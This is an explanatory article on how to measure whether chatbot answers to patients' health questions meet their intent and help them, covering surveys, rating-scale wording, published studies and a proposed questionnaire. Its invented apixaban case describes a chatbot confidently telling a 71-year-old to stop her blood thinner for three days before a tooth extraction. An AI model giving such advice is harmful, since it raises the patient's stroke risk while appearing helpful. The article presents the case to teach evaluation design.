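# Measuring whether chatbot answers to patients' health questions meet the user's intent and are helpful

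## What patients ask chatbots and how the answers can be judged

Researchers can ask clinicians, or patients and other lay people, to evaluate chatbot answers to health questions. Clinicians can check whether the medical content is correct. Patients, who ask such questions themselves, usually judge whether an answer addresses what the person wanted to know and whether it helps. To run an evaluation with patients, researchers must decide which questions to use, who should score the answers and what conclusions the scores can support. Most of these decisions depend on what people ask chatbots.

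The chatbots discussed here, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. Developers train such a model on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to respond to requests in conversation. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, contrast these chatbots with older health chatbots, which followed scripted dialogue trees or matched the user's words against a fixed store of knowledge. A language model composes each answer afresh and can answer the same question differently each time, so an evaluation covers only a sample of its possible answers, whereas an evaluator could in principle read every answer a scripted chatbot was able to give.

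### How many people ask

Surveys of American adults give fairly similar figures for health use of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of adults surveyed in June 2026 ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A May 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Use falls steeply with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over in the Pew survey. This matters when recruiting raters, because older adults take the most medicines but are the least likely to have asked a chatbot a health question.

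OpenAI's own count is much larger because it covers users worldwide. According to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026.

The share of chatbot use that concerns health depends on how it is counted. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) put healthcare at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* examined 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which an opt-in panel of Americans agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of 28 subjects. The share rose to 22% when the study used a classifier to check every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as health.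 These figures can all be right because they measure different things. OpenAI counted messages worldwide, while the Rutgers study counted conversations from a volunteer panel in one country. The 22% figure also includes conversations that are not mainly about health, such as a chat about a holiday that includes a question about vaccinations.

### What they ask

In Pew's survey, a quarter of all adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing a symptom, 22% to learn about treatments and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Another 20% use them to understand laboratory results, 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable talking about and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Emotional support, which a survey about medical reasons can easily miss, made up 20% of the health conversations in the Rutgers data, while questions about a symptom or condition made up about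 a quarter. OpenAI counts between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, from comparing plans to disputing a bill.

The person asking is often not the patient. Among parents in the Rutgers panel, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. A parent asking about a feverish toddler may want to know whether to go to hospital tonight, which a thorough explanation of the causes of fever would not answer.

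One person's needs also shift over the course of an illness. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to understand medical jargon and prepare for conversations with their clinicians. They also used them for company, and sometimes to negotiate a treatment decision with the clinician who had proposed it. The study is too small to show how common each use is, but it does show that a single question, read without the context of the patient's illness, may reveal little about why the patient asked it.

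The most important distinction for evaluation is between general information questions and individual treatment questions. A *general information question*, such as "What does an HbA1c test measure?", has much the same correct answer for everyone: the test reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. An *individual treatment question* asks what one particular person should do, and the answer depends on that person's history, results and wishes. An example is "My HbA1c is 7.4% and metformin upsets my stomach, should I switch to something else?" A good answer needs to consider the person's kidney function, other medicines, the dose and form of metformin, and how much the stomach trouble bothers them. Answers to the two types tend to score differently, so evaluators have reason to keep them separate.

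The line between general and individual questions is less clear than the definitions suggest. "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" reads like a request for general information, and a chatbot can answer it as one, but for someone with failing kidneys it is an individual question, even if they don't mention their kidneys. Pew's categories do not separate the two kinds of question either. The 22% who ask about treatments include people curious about how a drug works and people deciding whether to take it.

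A chatbot can only give an individual answer if the person supplies the details, and not everyone is willing to. Of the chatbot health users Pew surveyed, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. OpenAI made sharing easier in July 2026, when it began letting eligible users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). If many people connect their data, individual treatment questions will probably make up more of the traffic, and test sets full of textbook questions will resemble real use even less.

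### Four qualities of an answer

An answer can be good or bad in at least four ways. *Accuracy* is how well its statements agree with current medical knowledge. *Safety* is whether acting on the answer could harm the person, and an answer can be unsafe because of what it leaves out as well as what it says. *Intent fulfilment* is how well the answer addresses what the person wanted to know; some studies call it intent capture or relevance. *Perceived helpfulness* is how useful a rater judges the answer to be. It differs from measured benefit, which would require evidence that people who read the answer understood more, made better choices or ended up healthier.

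Judging accuracy and safety requires an *expert rating*, a score that a clinician gives an answer, usually for accuracy, completeness or possible harm. The clinician needs only knowledge of the field to rate an answer to a general information question. Answers to individual treatment questions are harder to rate because the clinician also needs facts about the patient, which a two-sentence test question rarely contains. Two competent doctors may then disagree about whether an answer is safe simply because they have imagined different patients.

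Only the person who asked a question knows for certain what they wanted to find out, so they are best placed to judge whether an answer fulfilled their intent. Most studies cannot reach that person and use a stand-in. This may be a *lay rater*, who has no medical training and scores answers to questions that somebody else wrote, or a *patient rater*, who also has the condition or is in care for it. A patient rater who has had the same operation can make a better guess at why someone asked about it, but is still guessing. Clinicians can also guess, drawing on years of hearing such questions but also on habits about what patients ought to want to know.

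Perceived helpfulness has no outside standard because it measures how useful the rater found an answer. An expert can say the rater was wrong to find it useful, but that doesn't change the score.

Lay people's own reports suggest that they should not also be asked to score accuracy. In the KFF poll, 44% of adults were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell true from false in health information from a chatbot. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health at least monthly (69%, against 51% of people who used it occasionally or never). KFF did not test whether the confident respondents were any better at telling true from false, so frequent use may improve people's judgment or only make them more comfortable with chatbots.

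An older survey hints at how lay people respond when a questionnaire asks them about accuracy anyway. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people in May 2024 to rate each source they had used over the past year on accuracy, helpfulness, trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of understanding. The median rating was 4 on a five-point scale for all five qualities, whether the source was a search engine, social media or a chatbot. Equal medians can hide differences between individuals, and only 63 respondents had used chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini that have since been replaced. Still, one would expect this pattern if people formed a single favourable impression of a source and reported it five times. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 had followed the chatbot's advice and 12 had cross-checked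 it.

Approval has stayed high with newer models. In Pew's 2026 survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings measure perceived helpfulness, as users remember it, and people who were disappointed by the answers may have stopped using chatbots for health and so not been counted.

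Scores on medical examinations, which developers and newspapers often quote, measure accuracy and very little else. A typical item describes a case in a paragraph and offers four or five options, and the score is the share of items on which the model picks the correct one. The examiners have already selected the relevant facts and turned a patient's worry into a question with one answer, which is a large part of the work in a real consultation. Some items concern danger, such as which drug to avoid in pregnancy, but every item is worth one mark, so a harmless mistake loses as many marks as a fatal one. Because the model only has to pick options, the score also doesn't measure whether it can write an answer that a frightened person with no medical training could follow.

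Much of the research has stayed close to this kind of testing. Wang and colleagues reviewed 286 studies published or available online by July 2025. Of these, 52 involved no people and 85 involved people only to rate chatbot output or to supply material for comparison, so nearly half of the studies did not examine what an answer did for a person who read it.

### One question about a blood thinner

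An invented case shows how an answer can do well on some of the four qualities and badly on others. A woman of 71 takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain. On Monday evening she tells a chatbot that she is having a tooth out on Thursday and asks whether she should stop her blood thinner first. Dentists commonly remove a single tooth while the patient stays on the drug, and control the bleeding by packing and stitching the socket. A larger extraction or poor kidney function can change the plan, which the dentist and the prescribing doctor should settle. If she stops the drug on her own, she raises her risk of a stroke.

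Suppose the chatbot tells her that apixaban blocks factor Xa, a protein that blood needs to clot, that half of a dose is gone from the blood in about twelve hours, and that people on such drugs tend to bleed for longer after dental work. A clinician scoring accuracy would find nothing to correct. But the answer misses her intent because it doesn't tell her what to do with Tuesday's tablets, and the mention of bleeding might even encourage her to skip them.

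A different reply opens with "No, not on your own initiative", explains that the interruption of direct oral anticoagulants depends on haemorrhagic risk, thromboembolic risk and renal function, and ends by advising her to consult her care team. This reply is safe and answers her question, but it is nearly useless to her because she cannot follow the explanation and does not know whether to ring her dentist, family doctor or cardiologist, and Thursday is three days away. She would probably rate it high on intent fulfilment and low on helpfulness. A retired nurse on the same rating panel might find it perfectly helpful, which is a reason to report who the raters were.

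The dangerous reply is also the friendliest. She reads that surgeons often have patients stop apixaban 48 hours before an operation, so she should take her last tablet tonight, take none through Thursday, and start again on Friday morning once the bleeding has settled. The reply also includes a tip about soft food. Surgeons do often stop apixaban that early for larger operations, but doing so for one tooth leaves a woman with atrial fibrillation without the drug's protection for more than three days. Yet she asked whether to stop and got a clear yes, with dates and a reason, so she has every reason to give the reply top marks on the two questions patients are usually asked in evaluations.

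An answer that does well on all four counts could be quite short. It would tell her to keep taking the tablets as usual unless her dentist or prescribing doctor says otherwise. It would also tell her to call the dental surgery on Tuesday morning, give the name and dose of the drug, mention any kidney trouble, and ask what to do about Thursday morning's tablet. Some raters will mark this answer down because she still has to make a call, whereas the reply with the timetable seemed to settle the matter immediately.

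## Wording the questions on intent and helpfulness

Whether the woman on apixaban gives a reply full marks depends on both the reply and the questionnaire. Even with simple-sounding questions like "Did this answer your question?" and "How helpful was it?", the wording and the response options can both change the score substantially.

### The Med-PaLM questions

Google researchers wrote an early version of both rating questions to test Med-PaLM, a language model they had adapted to medicine. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) collected three answers to each of 140 consumer questions. One came from Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model, one from Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM further tuned on clinicians' example answers, and one from a clinician. Five lay raters in India judged the answers, with one rater per answer. Both models are long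 out of date, but later researchers borrowed the rating questions.

The first question was "How well does the answer address the intent of the question?" Despite the words "how well", raters could only choose between saying that the answer addressed the query and saying that it did not. The second was "How helpful is this answer to the user?", with a note that an answer might help by letting the user draw a conclusion or by clarifying next steps. Raters had three options for this question, and the published helpfulness figures count only the top one. The preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), gives the full breakdown.

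| Lay rating, % of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the intent | 90.8 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| Helpful | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |
| Somewhat helpful | 26.4 | 16.1 | 7.0 |
| Not helpful | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Helpful or somewhat helpful | 87.0 | 96.4 | 98.1 |

The share of answers rated helpful differs by 30 points between Flan-PaLM and the clinicians, while the intent scores differ by only 5. Much of this contrast comes from the rating options, so it is weak evidence that the models understood what people wanted almost as well as clinicians did and were merely worse at helping. A rater who found an answer so-so could mark it "somewhat helpful", which counts as a failure in the published figure. On the intent question, a rater who thought an answer half addressed the question had to pick yes or no, and probably tended to pick yes. If "somewhat helpful" counts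 as a success, the gap in helpfulness falls from 30 points to 11.

The rest of the gap probably exists because the intent and helpfulness questions measure different things. For example, the collection that supplied most of the 140 questions includes the query "Is blood in phlegm serious?" An answer addresses the intent of that query if it discusses whether blood in phlegm is serious, which nearly any fluent model can do. To count as helpful, it must also give the reader a conclusion or something to do.

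The raters also could not check anyone's real intent. A hundred of the 140 questions were suggestions that a search engine showed to everyone who typed in a condition or symptom, so no particular person had asked them. A man who coughed up blood this morning and a student revising for an exam could both pick the same suggestion, and the raters could only go by its most obvious meaning.

The clinicians who rated the same answers found important omissions in 47.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 15.3% of Med-PaLM's and 11.1% of those written by clinicians. Lay helpfulness scores follow the same order, with Med-PaLM 20 points above Flan-PaLM. However, the clinicians found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of those written by clinicians. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning made the answers more detailed, which reduced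 omissions but left more room for mistakes.

The lay raters still had good reason to prefer Med-PaLM, since clinicians judged 5.9% of its answers potentially harmful, compared with 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's. But the lay raters' helpfulness scores seem to have depended much more on how complete an answer was than on whether everything in it was correct.

### A new cut-off and longer answers

*Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used the same 140 questions to evaluate Med-PaLM 2, the successor model. This time three lay raters, from a pool of six in India, scored each new answer. The preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), reports that Med-PaLM 2 directly addressed the intent in 89.3% of ratings, compared with 73.6% for Med-PaLM. Its answers were rated extremely helpful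 64.3% of the time, compared with 17.1% for Med-PaLM.

The older model's figures are puzzling, because the first study reported 94.4% for intent and 80.3% for helpfulness for Med-PaLM on the same questions. The words "directly" and "extremely" suggest stricter cut-offs, which could explain the drop, but the researchers also write that they took Med-PaLM's ratings from the first study. Comparing Med-PaLM 2's 64.3% for helpfulness with Med-PaLM's original 80.3% would lead readers to conclude wrongly that the newer model was less helpful. Helpfulness percentages from two studies are comparable only if the raters chose from the same options and the researchers counted the same ones as helpful.

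Med-PaLM 2 also wrote longer answers, with a median of 794 characters, against about 566 for Med-PaLM and 338 for physicians. The researchers acknowledge that length may have raised the model's ratings. Some of the extra text was useful. When asked for the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM named three antibiotics in a single sentence. Med-PaLM 2 added that the choice of drug depends on things like age and pregnancy, and that patients should drink fluids and finish the course. A lay rater could reasonably find that more helpful. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in the first study the clinicians' shorter answers scored higher for helpfulness than Med-PaLM's.

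### The same questions on a scale from 0 to 10

If two or three options are too coarse, a longer scale seems the obvious fix. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Improved Patient Access and Self-Management*, a study in the dental implant department of a Shanghai hospital. They surveyed outpatients about their worries over gum disease and dental implants and condensed the results into 40 questions. In September 2023 they put these to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard (now Gemini), and they had a panel of specialists answer them too. Five lay users then scored the shuffled, unlabelled answers.

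The questions were worded almost exactly like Google's, but raters scored each answer from 0 to 10. For intent, 0 meant "does not address query" and 10 meant "addresses query". For helpfulness, 0 meant "not helpful at all" and 10 meant "very helpful".

The scores hardly differed. Mean intent ratings ranged from 8.94 for ChatGPT-3.5 to 9.19 for the specialists, and mean helpfulness ratings from 8.72 for Bard to 9.09 for the specialists. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with five raters this is weak evidence that the answers were equally good. The chatbots' answers averaged 326 to 357 words and the specialists' averaged 125, but the longer answers were not rated visibly higher.

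Dentists scored the same answers from 0 to 10 for appropriateness and did find a difference, giving Bard 8.51 and the specialists 9.60. So a scale of this length can show a difference between answers when the raters are able to see one.

The labels probably contributed to the high lay scores. The label for a 10 was only "Addresses query", so an answer that dealt with the question at all could reasonably get the top score. Lv and colleagues also removed extreme values before averaging, which makes the mean more stable but can discard the score of the one rater who found an answer useless.

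The problem persists with newer models. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang et al., 2026), American caregivers rated answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on a five-point scale. The median was 4 for every quality they rated. The researchers suspect that five points were too few to separate good answers from very good ones, but the Shanghai scores also clustered near the top on a ten-point scale.

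### Choosing the options

A yes/no question is quick to answer and easy to report. It suits things with a natural threshold, such as whether the reader knows whom to call. It works badly for intent, because neither yes nor no is accurate for a person who asked two things and got an answer to one.

A five-point scale allows for partial success and is short enough to label every point, so a rating of "moderately helpful" has a fairly definite meaning. A scale from 0 to 10 offers finer steps but usually has labels only at the ends, so raters may use it inconsistently, and one person's 7 may be another's 9. When most answers are decent, the label on the top option probably matters more than the number of points. Labelling it "extremely helpful" rather than "helpful" lets raters separate an excellent answer from an ordinary good one.

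Some researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes the item "Overall, I found the AI chatbot to be helpful", rated on a five-point scale. Agreement items are easy to write, but some people tend to agree with any statement, which raises the score. A direct question with options from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful" avoids that. Agreement scores can still be low when people dislike what they get. In that study's health conversations, held under two conditions designed to test steering, participants gave mean scores of 2.73 and 2.99 out of 5 to a statement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them decide.

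Length and tone need a different kind of scale, because an answer can err in either direction. If a rater gives an answer 2 out of 5 for length, the developer can't tell whether to shorten or extend it. Choosing between "too short", "about right" and "too long" takes the rater no more time and makes the needed change clear. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) mixes the two formats, with a rating from 1 to 10 for the whole conversation, one from 1 to 5 for tone, and separate questions on length and on the balance between emotional support and practical advice. The researchers could then count, for example, how many people found the replies too practical. The drawback of mixing formats is that a 7 on one item cannot be compared directly with a 4 on another.

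### Helpful to whom?

Google asks raters whether the answer is helpful "to the user", so they have to imagine somebody else. A healthy man of 30 might rate a long explanation of blood thinners as helpful because it looks thorough and he assumes somebody needs it.

Raters asked "Would this have helped you?" report their own reactions, which they know more about than other people's. If the answer is about a blood thinner, the question is still hypothetical for raters who have never taken one, and they may say the answer wouldn't have helped because they have no use for the information. Adding a condition makes the task clearer: "If you had asked this question, how helpful would this answer have been to you?" Patients who take the drug will find this version easier to answer than lay raters who don't.

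Ratings of how well a chatbot understood the user's intent are much more trustworthy when people rate answers to their own questions, because they have little need to guess what the asker meant. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants discussed a health question of their own with each of two chatbots, in random order, for at least three minutes each. They then rated each chatbot on six points, including how helpful it was, how well it understood their goal and whether it tailored its replies to their situation.

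When people rate answers to their own questions, two chatbots are harder to compare, because one may happen to get the easier questions unless each person tries both. Only one person can rate each answer from the asker's point of view. Clinicians also need to see the conversation to check the advice. Participants in *Towards Better Health Conversations* could choose to upload theirs. In the study of young adult caregivers, the application did not store conversations, so the results came entirely from the questionnaire and nobody could check whether a highly rated reply was right.

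### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

A rater can also see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. This removes the effect of how generous each rater is, since a lenient rater and a harsh one can both prefer the same answer. In the data from Huang and colleagues, a caregiver one standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving a higher overall score, even after allowing for how they had rated the answer's individual qualities.

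The Med-PaLM 2 researchers used both methods, though with physicians as raters. When physicians scored answers one at a time on the 140 questions, the model's answers and those of other physicians scored about the same. When they compared pairs of answers on 1,066 questions, they preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria. They thought the model's answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of pairs and chose the physician's in 11.8%, with the rest tied. Using more questions also makes differences easier to detect, so the clearer preference can't be attributed to the paired format alone.

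A preference shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. If two replies both told the woman to stop her apixaban for three days, raters would still prefer one. They may also favour the longer answer, since a short one can look thin beside it. Physicians' choices may not match patients', because the physicians judged points such as consensus and reasoning, which lay raters mostly cannot assess.

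The wording of the choice also matters. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes interviews in urban India in which people compared a chatbot that followed medical guidelines with one whose advice fitted local norms. They were asked, "Which bot's advice would you accept?" Someone might accept advice because their mother always said the same thing, without thinking it answered the question better. The researchers therefore also asked for a reason, and whether the person or a close relative had had the disease in the past six months.

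A study can get the benefits of both formats by having raters score each answer separately, which shows how good it is, and then say which of the two they would rather have received.

### What caregivers reward in an answer

An overall rating doesn't show why someone gave it, so Huang and colleagues tried to find the reasons. They recruited 191 people in the United States who were the main caregiver of a child, and compiled 40 questions about common childhood infections. GPT-4o answered each question in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver saw two answers to each of three questions, and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction. This gave 1,146 sets of ratings.

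The researchers then estimated how strongly each quality was linked to satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. They expressed the link as an odds ratio, where 1 means no link and 2 means that each extra point on that quality doubles the odds of a higher satisfaction score.

| Quality | What caregivers rated | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Answers the question, for example by guiding next steps or showing how urgent the problem is | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) |
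| Thoroughness | Depth and detail | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) |
| Accuracy | Whether it seems correct | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) |
| Readability and style | Tone, structure and formatting | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) |
| Credibility | Whether it seems believable | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Empathy | Warmth and care | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) |
| Clarity | How easy the content is to understand | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) |
| Comprehensiveness | How many aspects it covers | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) |

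If a caregiver had a 50% chance of giving an answer the top satisfaction score, one more point for usefulness would raise that chance to about 72%. One more point for comprehensiveness would raise it to 51%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

These figures don't prove that making an answer more useful causes satisfaction. The same person gave all the scores within minutes, so one favourable impression may have raised them all. "Useful" and "satisfying" are also close in meaning. The definition of usefulness covers both answering the question and guiding next steps. It therefore combines intent fulfilment with perceived helpfulness, and the study cannot show which matters more.

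Before seeing any answers, more than 80% of the caregivers gave accuracy high or very high importance, and they rated credibility equally important. After they saw answers, however, their satisfaction was more closely tied to usefulness and thoroughness. That makes sense if people care about accuracy but cannot easily check it, while they can see whether an answer gives them something to do.

The caregivers' comments also cover references, reasoning and length, which the eight ratings don't measure directly. There are only counts for these, not odds ratios. Of 415 negative comments, 120 were about answers that were too long or slow to reach the point. One caregiver described trying to read a long reply while looking after a sick child and being "overwhelmed by too much fluff". A lack of detail came up in 116 comments. The two complaints don't necessarily conflict, because people who wanted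 more detail often wanted one particular thing. Seventy-seven comments mentioned the lack of practical advice on what to do next, 49 the lack of credible sources and 46 the lack of an explanation for the chatbot's recommendation.

Seventy-seven comments called an answer cold, while 37 called one too empathetic. Caregivers welcomed a reminder to consult a doctor when the answer concerned a dose or a serious symptom, but found it patronising when the answer gave a basic fact. A higher rating for warmth or caution therefore doesn't always mean a better answer, and a question about tone should let people say that an answer was too warm or too cautious.

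### A recommended set of items

The following items would take a rater a few minutes per pair of answers.

| When | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer appears | What does the person asking want to find out? | One sentence in the rater's own words |
| After each answer | How fully does this answer tell the person what they wanted to know? | Not at all, a little, partly, mostly, completely |
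| After each answer | If you had asked this question, how helpful would this answer have been to you? | Not at all, slightly, moderately, very, extremely |
| After each answer | Would you know what to do next? | Yes, partly, no, nothing needs doing |
| After each answer | How was the length? | Too short, about right, too long |
| After each answer | Was anything missing? | What to do, when to get medical help, the reasons, the sources, something else, nothing |
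| After both answers | Which would you rather have received, and why? | First, second, no preference, with a comment |

The opening question requires raters to decide what the user wants to know before a chatbot's answer can influence them. If half the raters think "Is blood in phlegm serious?" comes from someone deciding whether to see a doctor tonight, and the other half think the person is just curious, their intent scores measure different things. People who bring their own question should write down what they want to find out, and the later items should use "you" throughout.

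Intent and helpfulness both get five labelled options here, so a wider spread of ratings on one of them is less likely to come from the format. With Med-PaLM, much of the wider spread did. Researchers should report how many ratings fell under each option, because a single percentage doesn't show which options they counted as favourable. The option "nothing needs doing" is for general information questions, since an answer about what an HbA1c test measures can be excellent without telling anyone to do anything.

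The table omits accuracy and possible harm because they need an expert rating. The reply that gave the woman on apixaban a timetable for stopping her tablets could score well on every item, including the one about knowing what to do next.

A small pilot can show whether people read the items as intended. In the Med-PaLM study, three clinicians tried the clinicians' items on 25 question-and-answer pairs from each dataset, and the researchers revised the instructions until the ratings converged. Huang and colleagues tried their items on 40 caregivers and merged those that overlapped too much, combining trust with credibility and formatting with readability. A pilot should also check whether intent and helpfulness overlap. If raters give the two nearly identical scores, it would help to ask a few of them to explain in their own words what each question meant.

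## Choosing the questions, the answers and the raters

Well-worded rating items can still produce a misleading result. Patients may never ask the questions being tested, the doctor's reply used for comparison may be two lines written in a hurry, or the raters may have little in common with the people who will use the chatbot.

### Where the questions come from

Few studies use questions that patients have submitted. *Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information* (Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared ChatGPT, and sometimes other models, with health professionals or clinical guidelines. Ten studies took their questions from lists of frequently asked questions on patient websites, six had physicians write them and one did both. Only three used questions from online platforms where patients submit them. Each study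 used between 8 and 251 questions.

Researchers like ready-made questions because they can match each one to a guideline and decide in advance what a correct answer contains. But such questions are usually easier than real ones. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* (2026) put 20 questions to five models, and the researchers wrote each question to have a single intent. A set like this doesn't test whether a chatbot overlooks part of a question that has several, so it would overstate how well any chatbot fulfils users' intent. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (2026) used 61 researcher-written questions and recommends that future studies use authentic questions in several languages.

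Search logs show which questions are common and how people phrase them. But people type fragments into a search engine and often write a paragraph to a chatbot, so the logs are a poor sample of what chatbots receive. The search suggestions used in the Med-PaLM studies had this weakness. A patient survey, like the one used for the Shanghai dental questions, shows what worries people in a particular clinic, but when researchers condense the replies into a list, they lose the reasons people gave for asking.

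Posts on public forums keep the asker's own words, including the digressions and the fear. However, they come from people who are willing to describe their symptoms to strangers, and older posts and their replies may be in a model's training data. Messages to a clinic are closer to ordinary care. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025) used messages from people with cancer and had a panel of patients rate the replies. But the clinician who answered a clinic message could usually open the patient's record, while the chatbot is given only the message. Researchers must also remove identifying details before sharing a message, and a rare diagnosis or an unusual job may be both identifying and medically important.

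Even a long message can leave its reader guessing at the intent. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reprints in full a forum post by a 28-year-old whose cardiologist is checking for aortic coarctation, a narrowing of the main artery from the heart. The poster has read that people who go untreated live to 35 on average, and asks whether the diagnosis seems unlikely and whether the outlook is good if it is right.

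The doctor who replied explained that the figure of 35 applies to people who never get treatment. ChatGPT described the condition, wrote that the outlook depends on many factors and suggested a mental health professional, but didn't mention the figure. A rater who thinks the poster mainly wants to know about dying at 35 will score the doctor's reply much higher on intent, while one who reads the two questions literally may score the replies about the same. Even if ten raters agree, they may have made the same guess about what the poster wanted.

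Ideally, people rate answers to their own questions, as in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. When that isn't practical, researchers can ask each patient who contributes a question to add a sentence on why they are asking, so that raters can compare the answer with that purpose. Researchers should leave that sentence out of the chatbot's prompt unless the patient would have typed it anyway.

### Forum doctors and other comparisons

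In a well-known early study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer strangers' medical questions. They gave each question to ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its public release. Three health professionals then read each pair of replies without knowing which was the physician's, chose the better one, and scored both on five-point scales for quality of information and for empathy.

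| | ChatGPT, December 2022 | Forum physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations (95% interval 75.0% to 81.8%). They were clinicians and, as EBSCO's *Physicians vs. AI Chatbots* points out, had co-authored the study. No patients rated the replies, although Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient’s questions* (2023) presented the result as showing that patients prefer AI responses to physicians' responses. The raters also did not score intent fulfilment or helpfulness.

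Ruben and colleagues later gave 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 American adults recruited online. Each person read one question and one reply, and rated the reply while imagining they had asked the question. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.60 for the physicians' replies, and also scored higher on quality, trust and liking. So clinicians aren't the only people who preferred ChatGPT's replies. However, the lay raters read the same answers from 2022, so their scores don't describe any current model.

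Raters in both studies also read replies from the same physicians. Ruben and colleagues warn that these forum replies probably don't show how doctors write to their own patients. The forum doctors were anonymous volunteers with no continuing responsibility for the person who asked. In both studies, then, raters preferred answers from an early ChatGPT to brief replies by volunteer doctors on Reddit.

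Other comparisons have given different results. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians clearly beat ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, and ChatGPT's responses contained factually wrong information three to eight times as often as the physicians' did. The questions were complex and came from health professionals, so the choice of comparison answers can't explain the whole reversal. Empathy scores are more consistent. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher on average.

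A sensible comparison is whatever the person would otherwise have used. The woman on apixaban wrote on a Monday evening, when her realistic alternatives were a web search, the leaflet in the tablet box or waiting until the surgery opened. Each alternative tests something different:

- Specialists who have time and payment show how good an answer can be, though few patients can get such an answer the same evening.
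- A clinic's real replies show what patients receive now, including the short and late ones.
- A leaflet has usually been through expert checking, but it can't respond to an individual's details and will lose on intent for that reason alone.
- Web search is hard to represent with one page. Participants need to do the searching themselves, because choosing between results is part of the work.
- A second chatbot helps someone decide which chatbot to use, but not whether to use one at all.

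### Length as a confounder

ChatGPT's replies in the Ayers study were four times as long as the physicians'. Length is a confounder because it differs between the two groups and may itself affect the ratings. Raters who preferred ChatGPT may have liked what it wrote, or just that it gave a full reply instead of two or three sentences.

Statistical adjustment for length is a weak remedy here. The middle half of the physicians' replies ran from 17 to 62 words, and the middle half of ChatGPT's from 168 to 245. Few replies from the two sources were of similar length, so an adjusted result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the gap in length.

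Adjusting for length can also remove a real benefit, because longer replies have room for warning signs, reasons and next steps. Research assistants working for Ruben and colleagues scored the replies on several features, using a three-point scale. ChatGPT's replies seemed less hurried than the physicians' (averaging 1.11 against 2.42) and encouraged the patient to follow up more (2.71 against 1.61). Some of the extra words were therefore useful.

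A better approach is to vary length on purpose. Researchers can collect the doctor's answer, the chatbot's usual answer, and a second chatbot answer limited to the length of the doctor's. Comparing the limited answer with the doctor's shows which is better at equal length, and comparing it with the chatbot's usual answer shows what the extra words add. If the doctors write new answers for the study, researchers can also give them a target length and enough time to reach it.

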